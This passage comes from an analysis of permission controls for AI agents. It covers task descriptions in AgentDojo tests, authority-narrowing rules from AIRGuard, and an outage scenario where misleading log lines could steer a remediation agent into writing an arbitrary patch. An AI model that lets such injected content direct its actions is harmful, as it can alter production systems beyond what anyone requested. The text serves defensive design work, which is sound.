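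Muruaga's gateway relies on a task description that lists the permitted resources and actions. The description must exist before the session starts, and the agent cannot change it. In the AgentDojo tests, software produced it by looking for keywords that Muruaga had chosen for each setting. Requests in a company are much more varied than those in the tests, and a description broad enough to cover them would also permit more attacks.

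*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test cannot also change the system that builds and releases the software. *AIRGuard* (2026) adds that each step may narrow the task's authority but never expand it, and that outside content may inform an agent but not authorise anything. These rules are sensible, but someone still has to decide what the original task allows. Secure hardware does not help with that either, because it can prove which program ran at each step but not that the steps preserved the meaning of the original request, as *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains.

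The outage case is especially difficult because no person made the request. The on-call agent asked for "the code change that would solve this problem", and it based its understanding of the problem on the logs. If the remediation agent's harness treats the message as a trusted instruction, it also indirectly trusts the logs, but if it treats the message as data, the remediation agent has no instruction to write anything.

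The company could avoid part of the problem by approving a short list of responses in advance, such as reverting the latest code change, restarting the service or paging an engineer. A quarantined model, like the one in FIDES, could read the logs and choose from the list. A misleading log line could then lead the model to choose the wrong response, but not to introduce an arbitrary patch. Reverting a change might still be harmful if the change had fixed a security flaw, so the company might require approval for that option.

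Some outages need new code, which a menu of predefined actions cannot include. The on-call engineer or another model must still judge whether the patch does only what the outage requires.
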